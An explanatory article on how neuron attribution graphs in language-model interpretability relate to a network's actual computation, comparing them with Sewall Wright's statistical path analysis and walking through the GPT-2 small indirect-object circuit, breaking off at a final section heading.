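# When neuron attribution graphs reflect the computation a network actually performs

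## What a neuron attribution graph claims about a network

A neuron attribution graph is a diagram of which units in a neural network influenced which others, and the output, while the network processed one input or carried out one task. Each node is a unit, and each edge is an arrow labeled with the calculated influence of the unit at its tail on the unit at its head. Researchers use these graphs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what mechanisms a network has learned. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

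*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents graphs of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graph for that question contains groups of neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for producing the word "Austin". The numbers on its arrows are calculated with a formula, so the causal reading of the graph, that the network first worked out the state and then its capital, is only as reliable as the formula's assumptions.

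### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. Most language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one step of it as

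h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the attention part of the layer adds and f(l) is what the MLP part adds.

Attention moves information between token positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head calculates an attention pattern, which is a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that these are two separable operations. The pattern determines where information comes from, and other weights determine what the head carries across.

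The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. A neuron is one of the numbers the nonlinear function outputs, and its value on a given input is its activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the term more broadly, calling any single coordinate of any internal vector a neuron, whether or not a nonlinear function comes before it. They contrast neurons with features, which are units learned by a second model trained to re-express the network's activity more sparsely.

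Normalisation rescales the vector before each attention or MLP layer, for instance by dividing it by the square root of its mean squared entry, so that its size stays steady. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each candidate next token. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often summarise a behaviour by the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents".

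### How an arrow gets its number

The gradient of an output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when the unit changes slightly. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the answer to a counterfactual question about how much the output would have changed, by a local linear approximation, if the unit's value had been slightly different.

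The usual weight of an edge from a source unit s to a target unit t is the source's activation times the derivative of the target with respect to the source:

weight(s → t) = activation of s × dt/ds

The derivative alone measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of zero may have a large derivative and still contribute nothing on this input, so the weight is the derivative multiplied by the activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses this weight for graphs of features. *ADAG* (2026) uses graphs whose nodes are input tokens, MLP neurons and output logits, and drops every neuron whose score falls below a threshold.

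A very small network shows the arithmetic. It has one input x, two neurons A and B, and an output y:

A = 2x  B = −x  y = 3A + B

With x = 1, A is 2, B is −1 and y is 5. The edge from A to y has weight 2 × 3 = 6, and the edge from B to y has weight −1 × 1 = −1. These weights add up to 5, the value of y. The derivative of y with respect to x is also 5, with 2 × 3 = 6 coming from the path through A and −1 × 1 = −1 from the path through B.

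This is the chain rule of calculus, written as a sum over paths:

dy/dx = sum, over all paths from x to y, of the product of the derivatives along the path

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, started by requiring that when influence is divided among paths, the parts add up to the whole, a property called conservation. They then observed that the chain rule gives one such division. The number of paths usually grows exponentially with the depth of the network, so listing them all is impractical in a large model. Backpropagation, which is also used for training, computes the total without listing the paths, in time proportional to the number of edges.

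As Du and colleagues point out, the total doesn't show which paths contributed to it. If B in the example is changed to −6x, the paths contribute 6 and −6, and the derivative of y with respect to x is zero, although the network performs as much computation as before. A good reason to draw a graph with separate arrows for A and B is that it shows this cancellation.

Activation-times-derivative weights do not multiply along a path the way bare derivatives do. The edge from x to A has weight 1 × 2 = 2 and the edge from A to y has weight 6, but the path contributes 6, not 12. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each edge weight into a flow by dividing it by the target's activation and multiplying by the target's own score for the output. For the edge from x to A, the flow is 2 / 2 × 6 = 6.

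### Interventions

An intervention sets an internal value by hand and runs the rest of the computation from there, whereas calculating a gradient leaves the network's values unchanged. In the example, setting A to zero lowers y by 6, to −1, and this drop equals the weight on A's arrow.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in a linear model, the input times the gradient always equals the drop in output from setting that input to zero, and that the same holds for any group of inputs together. The slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the effect of nudging a unit exactly predicts the effect of removing it. A transformer's neurons, attention patterns and normalisation make the relation between a unit and the output nonlinear, so gradient times input can misestimate the effect of removing the unit. *Understanding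 and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes gradient times input as a method that treats a complex network roughly as a linear one.

The main reason not to intervene every time is the amount of computation required. As *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains, interventions need a separate run of the network for each component, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

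Patching replaces a unit's value on one input with its value on another. For example, Marks and colleagues run the network on "The teacher", overwrite one neuron with its value on "The teachers", and record how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" changes. Ablation is the broader term for any intervention that removes a unit's information. The three main kinds are zero ablation, which sets the unit to zero; mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset; and resample ablation, which patches in its value from another input.

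The choice of baseline can change a neuron's measured effect a good deal. Suppose the small network's dataset consists of x = 1 and x = 0.5, so A takes the values 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5. On the input x = 1, zero ablation of A lowers y by 6, mean ablation lowers it by 1.5, and patching in A's value from the other input lowers it by 3. All three results are correct, each for a different baseline. A gradient estimate can match any of them if it uses the corresponding difference in A, for example (2 − 1.5) × 3 = 1.5 for mean ablation.

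Zero is the simplest baseline but the hardest to justify. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeros can push a model far from its usual states. The latter paper also says that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt is an English sentence about a subject and its verb, these methods leave intact whatever the network does for English sentences in general. This helps isolate one task, but ablating an indispensable unit can then show no effect.

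Mean and resample ablation can give different results. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while repeated resampling averages the effects of many different activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) emphasizes this difference. If a unit is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the next step squares it, mean ablation yields 1 and resampling yields 2 on average.

The description of an intervention must also specify which routes it covers. If we add a third neuron, C = −A, to the example and let y = 3A + B + C, then x = 1 now gives y = 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. Setting A to zero and letting C change in response lowers y by 4, which is A's total effect. Setting A to zero but holding C at −2 lowers y by 6, which is A's direct effect, the effect that passes through no other node in the graph. (Marks and colleagues call a unit's whole effect on the output its "indirect effect", so readers need to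 check how each paper uses these terms.) Which effects count as direct depends on which nodes the graph includes. If C is left out, the route through C becomes part of A's direct effect.

There are practical methods for separating direct effects from total effects. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes patching a node, which changes the input to everything downstream of it, from patching an edge, which changes the input to only one recipient. Arora, Wu and colleagues use gradients to get direct effects between neurons by blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between, and total effects by letting it through.

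### Why knowing every weight does not settle the matter

Anyone with a network's weights can recompute every activation and repeat an intervention with the same result each time. Economists and biologists who draw causal diagrams don't have this kind of access to the systems they study. Attribution graphs are still open to doubt, which may seem odd given that they are calculated from such complete information.

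A neuron attribution graph includes only a small part of the network's computation, so it may not reflect the whole. Every connection is present whenever the network runs, but only a small portion is likely to matter for any one prediction, and *Information Flow Routes* (2024) aims to extract that portion. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 at every token position. For the Dallas question, Arora, Wu and colleagues kept 257 high-scoring neurons, then picked 23 by hand because their descriptions were especially meaningful. Ameisen and colleagues, whose graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They calculate their graphs on a replacement model, a simplified stand-in for the network, which introduces a further difference between the graph and the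 network.

Whoever builds the graph also has to choose its units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. Lu and colleagues graphed the same network twice, once with groups of neurons as nodes and once with single neurons. The network's computation was the same, but the paths and the sizes of their contributions differed between the two graphs.

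A full causal account requires intervening on every combination of components, because their effects may not combine linearly. With n components there are 2^n combinations, so testing them all quickly becomes infeasible. The 23 hand-picked neurons would require more than eight million runs per input, and the 257 would require about 2.3 × 10^77.

### Four things a graph may be taken to say

People can draw different conclusions about a network from the same graph. The most modest is that the numbers add up. In the example, 6 and −1 make 5. This is weak evidence that the graph is right, because splitting the 5 into 2 for A and 3 for B would also add up but would be wrong about both. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats this property, called conservation, as a check that the graph is internally consistent. It uses ablation in the original model to test whether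 the graph predicts what happens there.

A somewhat stronger reading is that each weight gives the effect of a small change in a unit. The test is to nudge the unit in the original network and compare. Weights computed from gradients can fail this test because many methods alter the gradients first. ADAG, for example, leaves the forward computation intact but modifies the backward pass. One reason to do so is conservation, which requires the attributions to add up to the value they explain. Suppose a neuron's value is x times x. At x = 3 its value is 9 and its slope is 6, so activation times gradient gives 18, twice the neuron's value. Arora, Wu and colleagues halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two such quantities, which brings the attribution back to 9. However, the halved slope of 3 no longer gives the effect of a small change in the original network.

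Most readers probably want an even stronger claim, that the weight gives the effect of removing the unit. "The Texas neurons produced the answer" suggests that the answer would have been different without them. The test is to ablate the unit in the original network, using a stated baseline, and compare the measured change with the graph's prediction.

The most ambitious reading of a graph is that it also holds on other inputs. A graph for one question about Dallas could be right in every number and still not describe how the network answers a question about Chicago. Testing this reading requires inputs that were not used to build the graph. On a benchmark of subject-verb agreement, Arora, Wu and colleagues selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. Marks and colleagues also used held-out sentences, but began their measurement at layer 2, because units in the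 earliest layers tend to handle specific words and were not expected to carry over to sentences with different words. *Matryoshka attribution* also applies scores learned on one task to related tasks.

These readings are ordered by how much they require of the network, but satisfying one does not guarantee satisfying another. The halved gradient passes the addition test and fails the nudge test. Ablation effects can be perfectly accurate and still fail to add up, as when two units do the same job and removing either one alone changes nothing. Calling a graph faithful is therefore of little use without saying what it is faithful to. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions (such as small nudges or removals) and a tolerance.

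### Scoring a circuit

Ablating units one at a time does not show whether the chosen set is enough to do the job. A circuit is a small part of the network's computational graph that researchers put forward as the explanation of a behaviour, and the standard test ablates everything else. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the average logit difference between the right and the wrong verb. Write m(M) for the full model, m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) for the model with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues define circuit faithfulness as

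(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 2.5, the faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Subtracting m(∅), the fully ablated model's score, avoids crediting the circuit with what all the inputs have in common, which mean ablation leaves in place. A readable circuit can score far lower than 0.8. For example, the circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand for verbs separated from their subject by a relative clause had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

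The faithfulness score can exceed 1. In the original small network, with zero ablation, a circuit of A alone gives y = 6 where the full network gives 5, a faithfulness of 1.2, because the circuit leaves out the neuron that lowers y. Arora and colleagues object in *Matryoshka attribution* that such values can offset scores well below 1 when faithfulness is averaged over circuits of different sizes.

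Circuit completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness, but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network. If the model in the numerical example still scores 0.75 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Some papers use "completeness" for conservation, and Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness score" for a third quantity.) Measuring completeness can reveal omissions that faithfulness doesn't show. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, either of which is enough for the behaviour, a circuit with one copy can have a faithfulness of 1. But the behaviour survives when that copy is ablated, so the completeness is also near 1.

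When researchers ablate whole nodes, both scores measure only which neurons are in the circuit. A graph with the right neurons but the wrong edges between them would score the same as one with the right edges. Testing the edges requires cutting them, as Arora, Wu and colleagues did in a separate experiment.

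## Path analysis in statistics: Sewall Wright's diagrams and their critics

Path analysis is a statistical method for estimating the strength of each arrow in a causal diagram. A researcher draws the diagram from prior knowledge, measures the correlations between the variables, and uses them to calculate the strengths. Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, invented the method about a century before the neuron graphs of Llama appeared. The two kinds of diagram share much of their arithmetic, and in both the arrows can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

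According to *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022), Wright first wanted to know how far general growth, rather than growth specific to one body part, explained differences in bone size among small mammals. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him (2024) says that animal breeders were the main early users of path analysis and that it later became a standard technique in the social sciences.

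### Heredity, environment and the coats of guinea pigs

By 1920 Wright was at the US Department of Agriculture, studying guinea pigs with patches of white in their coats. He asked how much of the variation in pattern came from heredity and how much from environment. Dong (2024) explains in *Wright's path analysis* that Wright could not answer this with the usual methods, because a controlled experiment was not feasible and a correlation combines every route that connects two variables.

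Wright drew a diagram of two parents and two offspring from one litter. Arrows run from each parent's genetic constitution to its germ cells, from the germ cells to the offspring's constitutions, and from each animal's constitution to its coat. Three arrows point to each offspring's coat, from its heredity H, the environment E that litter-mates share before birth, and a residue D that Wright took to be mostly irregularity in development.

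Each arrow has a path coefficient. To define it, imagine holding all the other causes constant while the one in question varies as much as it normally does. The coefficient is the standard deviation the effect would then have, divided by the standard deviation it actually has. Suppose the percentage of white in the coat has a standard deviation of 20, and would have one of 13 if only heredity varied. Heredity's coefficient h is then 13/20 = 0.65, and its square, about 0.42, is heredity's share of the variance. If the causes are independent of each other and the diagram includes all of them, the shares add up to one:

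h² + e² + d² = 1

Wright got the other equations from the correlations between relatives. He multiplied the coefficients along each path connecting two animals' coats, then added up the paths. One path connects a parent and its offspring, through the parent's constitution, a germ cell and the offspring's constitution. Three connect a pair of litter-mates, one through each parent and one through the environment they shared. With b for the arrow from a constitution to a germ cell and a for the arrow from a germ cell to a constitution, this gives

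parent and offspring: r = h·b·a·h

litter-mates: r = 2(h·a·b·b·a·h) + e²

Mendel's laws of inheritance determine a and b. Under random mating their product is one half, so the correlation is ½h² between parent and offspring and ½h² + e² between litter-mates. Doubling the parent-offspring correlation gives heredity's share, h². Subtracting the parent-offspring correlation from the litter-mate correlation gives the environment's share, e², and the remainder is D's share.

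Dong reports that, for randomly bred animals, Wright attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, which leaves 0.3% for the shared environment. These shares imply correlations of about 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between litter-mates, so the environment's share depends on a difference of about 0.003. Nobody measured irregular development, the cause with the largest share. Its share would include the effects of anything that makes litter-mates differ, including errors in scoring their coats.

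Wright could check his estimate for heredity against inbred animals. His 1922 government bulletin, *Effects of Inbreeding and Crossbreeding*, described 23 families of guinea pigs from an experiment, begun in 1906, that mated only brothers with sisters. After enough generations, the animals in a line are almost identical genetically, so a sound method should find that heredity explains almost none of the variation among them. *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* reports that Wright's calculation found a significant genetic contribution in the outbred stock and none in the inbred line. This is good evidence that parents and offspring did not resemble each other only because they lived in similar conditions, since that resemblance should have survived the inbreeding.

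Genes still had a large effect on the coat of every inbred animal. The inbred families differed greatly, from an average of about 20% white in two of them to about 90% in two others. But heredity hardly varied within a family, so it could not explain why one animal was whiter than its brother. A path coefficient describes only a cause's contribution to the variation in a particular population, and mean ablation has the same limitation in a neural network.

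### The tracing rule

Wright set out the general method in "Correlation and Causation" (1921). He wrote that a correlation is "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence", and he wanted to measure each path separately. Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, highlight the two uses he proposed. Researchers can use the method to measure the strength of known causal relations or, when the relations are uncertain, to work out what a hypothesis about them implies and compare that with the data.

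The tracing rule determines which paths count towards a correlation. A path may go backwards along arrows and then forwards, or forwards all the way, but, as Wright put it in 1934, "never forward and then back". Paths that go back and then forward pass through a common cause, such as the mother of two litter-mates. If a path goes forward and then back, it passes through a common effect, which doesn't make its causes correlate. For example, heredity and prenatal environment both affect an animal's coat, but that gives no reason to expect animals with certain genes to have had a certain environment.

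*An overview of structural equation modeling* credits these diagrams with letting Wright quickly break a correlation into direct effects, indirect effects and common causes. The chain rule used for attribution graphs also multiplies along paths and adds the results, but it follows arrows only forwards. In the small network of the previous section, with A = 2x, B = −x and y = 3A + B, the derivative of y with respect to A is 3. But across inputs, y is always 5x and A is always 2x, so a statistician who recorded only A and y would find that y rises by 2.5 for each unit of A. That figure includes the route that goes backwards from A to x and then forwards through B to y.

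### Niles's objection and Wright's reply

Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University attacked path analysis in 1922. He was a follower of Karl Pearson, the statistician who had argued that science should replace the idea of causation with correlation. Niles first argued that causation could really differ from correlation only if there were some inherent necessity in nature, which nobody had proved.

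His other argument has lasted better. He thought no one could draw a fairly simple diagram in advance that truly represented how several variables act on each other. Every cause has its own causes, he argued, so a diagram that included all the important ones would have no logical stopping point and would grow to cover the universe.

Niles also presented examples in which the method seemed to produce impossible coefficients. Dong points out that Niles had left the arrowheads off his diagrams and later blamed the draughtsman. Without arrowheads, readers can't apply the tracing rule, because a common cause looks the same as a common effect. Direction affects even the simplest of Wright's equations. If the arrow between the coat and D ran the other way, D would no longer be a cause of the coat, and h² + e² + d² = 1 would become h² + e² = 1.

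Wright answered in 1923 that he had never made the "preposterous claim" that path coefficients provide a general formula for deducing causal relations. The method combines correlations with causal knowledge that the researcher must get from elsewhere. He also replied that in practice one can isolate a part of the universe well enough. In his last contribution, Niles accepted that the mathematics followed from the assumptions, but he did not accept the assumptions.

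Denis and Legerski conclude from this history that path analysis should be separated from talk of causes altogether, since nothing in the calculation makes a coefficient causal. That seems too strong, because the causal knowledge in the guinea pig study came from breeding experiments, and removing the genetic variation had the predicted result. But their argument applies to any diagram whose arrows have no such support, even if it fits the data well.

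### More unknowns than equations

A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the available evidence. In *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), Wright showed what happens when a quantity is not identifiable, using intelligence-test data that the psychologist Barbara Burks had collected in California. Burks had tested about 100 children living with their own parents, as well as the parents, and graded each home. She had similar data for about 200 children adopted at an average age of three months.

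In the families with biological children, the parents' average IQ correlated 0.86 with the grade of the home and 0.61 with the child's IQ. The grade of the home correlated 0.49 with the child's IQ. In Wright's diagram, the child's IQ depended on heredity and home environment, and the child's heredity could correlate with both the home and the parents' IQ. Given the observed 0.86, this leaves four unknowns and only three equations.

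Two incompatible answers reproduce all three correlations exactly. If the home has no effect, heredity has a coefficient of 1 and correlates 0.49 with the home and 0.61 with the parents' IQ. If the home instead has a coefficient of 0.49 and doesn't correlate with heredity, heredity has a coefficient of about 0.87 and correlates about 0.22 with the parents' IQ. Testing more families of the same kind, however many, would measure the correlations more precisely but wouldn't show which answer is right. Wright considered it a merit of the method that it exposed this problem.

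Wright got the missing equation from the adopted children, whose heredity should be independent of the homes they joined. For these children, the effect of the home equals its correlation with the child's IQ, 0.29. Assuming that homes affect children in much the same way in both groups, he carried over the ratio of the home's coefficient to heredity's. The equations then have one solution, with coefficients of about 0.27 for the home and 0.90 for heredity. The answer therefore depended on a different kind of data, in which adoption had broken the link between heredity and home, and on the assumption that the two groups were comparable.

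Even then, the size of heredity's share depended on the diagram. Wright's first version counted everything outside the measured home environment as heredity, which gave the largest possible share, about 81%. His second counted only gene effects that add together and went back a generation. It had twelve paths, but he could justify only nine equations, so he made further assumptions to supply the rest. *Missing compared to what?* gives his estimate of heritability from Burks's data as 0.50. Newton Morton's group at the University of Hawaii later applied path analysis to a larger collection that included the same data and estimated heritability at 0.75.

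### Diagrams that fit equally well

Identifiability concerns the numbers on a given diagram, but the data may also fail to determine which diagram is correct. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, and Y and Z have a correlation of 0.5. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, the tracing rule gives X and Z a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The reversed chain gives the same result, as does a fork in which Y causes both X and Z. Diagrams that fit the same evidence equally well are called equivalent models.

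| Diagram | Correlation of X and Z | Setting X by hand changes | Setting Y by hand changes | Setting Z by hand changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.3 | Y and Z | Z | nothing else |
| Z → Y → X | 0.3 | nothing else | X | Y and X |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.3 | nothing else | X and Z | nothing else |

If the measured correlation between X and Z is 0.3, all three diagrams fit perfectly, and if it is 0.45, they all fail by the same amount. The data can still rule out some other diagrams. For example, a correlation of 0.3 would count against a diagram in which X and Z are independent causes of Y, because they would then not correlate at all. Intervening on Y would distinguish the three diagrams in the table, but a researcher with only survey data can't do that.

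In *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis*, Robert MacCallum and colleagues (1993) examined 53 published applications of path models and related models. They found that equivalent models routinely existed, often in large numbers, and that researchers almost always ignored them. In three studies they examined closely, some of the equivalent models made good sense as explanations. Columbia Public Health's guide *Path Analysis* warns that a good fit does not validate the causal hypothesis in the diagram.

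### Causes left out of the diagram

Burks's data also show how omitting a cause can make regression coefficients misleading. An ordinary regression finds the linear formula that best predicts a child's IQ from the parents' IQ and the grade of the home. The home's coefficient is +0.35 for adopted children and −0.13 for children living with their biological parents, as though a better home helped adopted children and harmed the others. Wright explained that these formulas are for prediction and have no biological interpretation. The regression leaves out the child's heredity, which is related to the parents' IQ in biological families but not in adoptive ones.

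A simpler case shows the mechanism. Let y = x + u, where x and u each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Raising x by one unit while leaving u alone raises y by exactly one unit. But in the data, cases where x is one unit higher also have a u that is half a unit higher on average, so regressing y on x alone gives

slope = covariance(x, y) / variance(x) = (1 + 0.5) / 1 = 1.5

The slope is correct for predicting y from x, but it overstates the effect of changing x by 50%. If the correlation between x and u were −0.5, the slope would be 0.5, which is too low. If x and u were uncorrelated, leaving u out would not bias the slope.

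This gives a partial answer to Niles. Dong explains that a diagram doesn't have to include the whole history of the universe, as long as the causes entering from outside are effectively independent of one another. The social scientist Herbert Simon stated the corresponding condition in the 1950s, that all other influences on x must be uncorrelated with all other influences on y. Denis and Legerski consider this condition highly unlikely to hold in practice. They quote the sociologist Hubert Blalock, who wrote in 1964 that no one can ever test empirically whether all relevant variables have been controlled.

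In *As Others See Us* (1987), the statistician David Freedman examined a published path analysis of schooling and social mobility. The model assumed straight-line relationships, the same coefficients for everyone, and errors independent of the causes. Freedman argued that analysts who interpret the coefficients as effects must justify these assumptions about the process that produced the data, and that path analysts seldom did. Wright could draw on Mendel's laws, but his assumptions were also open to question. Dong notes that genes can have different effects in different environments, in which case no single coefficient for heredity is right.

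### Dividing an effect among its routes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defended causal diagrams by dropping the requirement that relationships be linear. A diagram in Pearl's approach makes explicit the assumptions about which variables may affect which. General rules then determine what one can learn from data if those assumptions are true.

Direct and indirect effects need more careful definitions when relationships are nonlinear. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the cause while holding the intermediate variable at a chosen value. The natural direct effect instead holds the intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the change. The natural indirect effect is the effect of keeping the cause as it was and moving the intermediate variable to the value it would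 have taken if the cause had changed.

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a nonlinear system they may not. For example, let M = X and Y = X × M. Raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. Changing X while holding M at 0 leaves Y at 0, so the natural direct effect is 0. Changing M while holding X at 0 also leaves Y at 0, so the natural indirect effect is 0 too. Y changes only when X and M both change. The equations don't determine how to divide the total effect between two arrows, so any graph that divides it relies on a convention the researcher chose. Transformers contain many such products. An attention head, for instance, multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight.

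Even perfect experiments on people can't isolate the effects along some routes. Suppose X affects W, and W affects Y both directly and through M. Measuring the effect of X through M alone would require M to respond as if W had changed and Y to respond directly to W as if it hadn't. No person can have both values of W at once. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl called a variable in W's position a recanting witness. They proved that, in diagrams without hidden common causes, experiments can identify the effect along a chosen set of paths exactly when there is no such variable.

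Many applied researchers ask only whether a treatment acts through one particular mediator, such as whether a training programme raises wages by raising confidence. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out two conditions for answering this. The treatment must be as good as random given people's background characteristics, and the mediator must be as good as random given those characteristics and the treatment. Assigning the training by lottery guarantees the first condition but not the second, because people who become more confident may differ in other ways that affect their wages. Since the data can't confirm the second condition, Imai and colleagues proposed calculating how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion changed.

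John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha (2010) doubted that experiments would make indirect effects easy to estimate. In *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* they pointed out that an intervention meant for one mediator may change others too, and that averages can mislead when people respond differently. Suppose a treatment raises the mediator by 2 in half the people, but the mediator has no effect on their outcomes. In the other half, the treatment doesn't change the mediator, though each unit of it would raise the outcome by 2. The treatment's average effect on the mediator is 1, and the average effect of each unit of the mediator on the outcome is also 1. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 1, even though the treatment changed nobody's outcome through the mediator.

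### What changes when the system is a neural network

Several of these difficulties don't arise in a trained network. The order of computation fixes the direction of every arrow, so a researcher never has to choose between a chain and its reverse. For example, a neuron in layer 5 can't affect one in layer 3 at the same token position. A network also has no equivalent of Wright's D, which stood for causes he couldn't observe, because every unit is an exact function of inputs that a researcher can read.

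Intervening on a network is easy enough that researchers can answer questions they couldn't answer about people. In the case of the recanting witness, a researcher can run the network once with the original X and once with the changed X, and save W from both runs. A third run can then pass the changed W to M and the original W directly to Y. This is the edge patching described earlier, and it works because a network, unlike a person, can repeat the same computation with its parts in different states. A researcher who sets the mediator directly also doesn't need the conditions that Imai and colleagues require.

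Omitted variables cause a different problem when the weights are gradients. In the example y = x + u, a gradient gives the arrow from x a weight of 1 whether or not u appears in the graph, because differentiating with respect to x holds u fixed. The weight is again inflated to 1.5 if it is estimated from recorded activity, as in methods based on how often units fire together, or if the graph describes a stand-in model trained to imitate the network's activity. With a gradient taken in the original network, omitting u only leaves part of y unexplained. Omitting a node that lies between two others is worse, because the path through it is then either counted as direct, as with neuron C earlier, or missing from the graph if the calculation blocked gradients at that node.

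Gradient attribution still assumes linearity, but over a smaller range. Wright used one straight line for a whole population of guinea pigs, while a gradient gives each input its own slope, which is assumed to hold all the way from the unit's actual value to the baseline. This can fail for a neuron that outputs zero until its input s reaches 1, and then outputs s − 1. At s = 1.2, the neuron outputs 0.2 with a slope of 1, so activation times gradient attributes 1.2 to s, even though setting s to zero lowers the output by only 0.2.

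The objection about averages also applies to graphs that describe a whole task rather than a single prompt. One neuron might drive another only on prompts about cities, while the second neuron affects the answer only on prompts about people. Averaging over both kinds of prompt gives each arrow a sizable weight, so the graph shows a path from the first neuron to the answer, although the network doesn't use that path on any prompt. Multiplying the weights along the path for each prompt before averaging avoids this error, but it doesn't help a reader see that the average graph covers two mechanisms.

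Equivalent models also arise for neural networks, in a different form. The network's full computation is known, so the competing models are summaries of it, each keeping some units and connections and dropping the rest. Cutting connections can distinguish summaries that ablating units can't, just as setting Y by hand distinguishes the diagrams in the table. How many summaries remain therefore depends on which interventions the researchers have tried. In networks small enough to search completely, more than one circuit can pass even a demanding set of tests.

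## A circuit found by intervention: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They found the circuit responsible mainly by intervening on the model. Researchers have since used this circuit as a reference for testing other methods, though later work showed that the reference also depends on assumptions.

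The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They also made comparison sentences with three different names. For example, Alice and Bob go to the store and Charlie gives someone a drink. These sentences keep the grammar but repeat no name, so they have no single right answer.

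### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, without showing which route the effect took. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the input of a later head. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and save every head's output from both runs.
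2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the three-name sentence, while holding all the other heads at their original values.
3. Save the value that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the saved value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLP layers. The MLPs are not nodes in this graph, so any effect that passes through them counts as part of the direct effect.

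Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that sharply lowered the logit difference when patched. They called these Name Mover Heads. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and they copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through each head's output weights, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

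They then traced what directs the Name Movers' attention to four heads in layers 7 and 8. These S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) read from the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from both occurrences of it. Tracing back one more step, they found Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and Induction Heads, which detect the same repetition using output from Previous Token Heads. Together these heads find the names, drop the repeated one and output the one that is left. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, possibly to limit the loss from confident mistakes.

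### What the 87% measured

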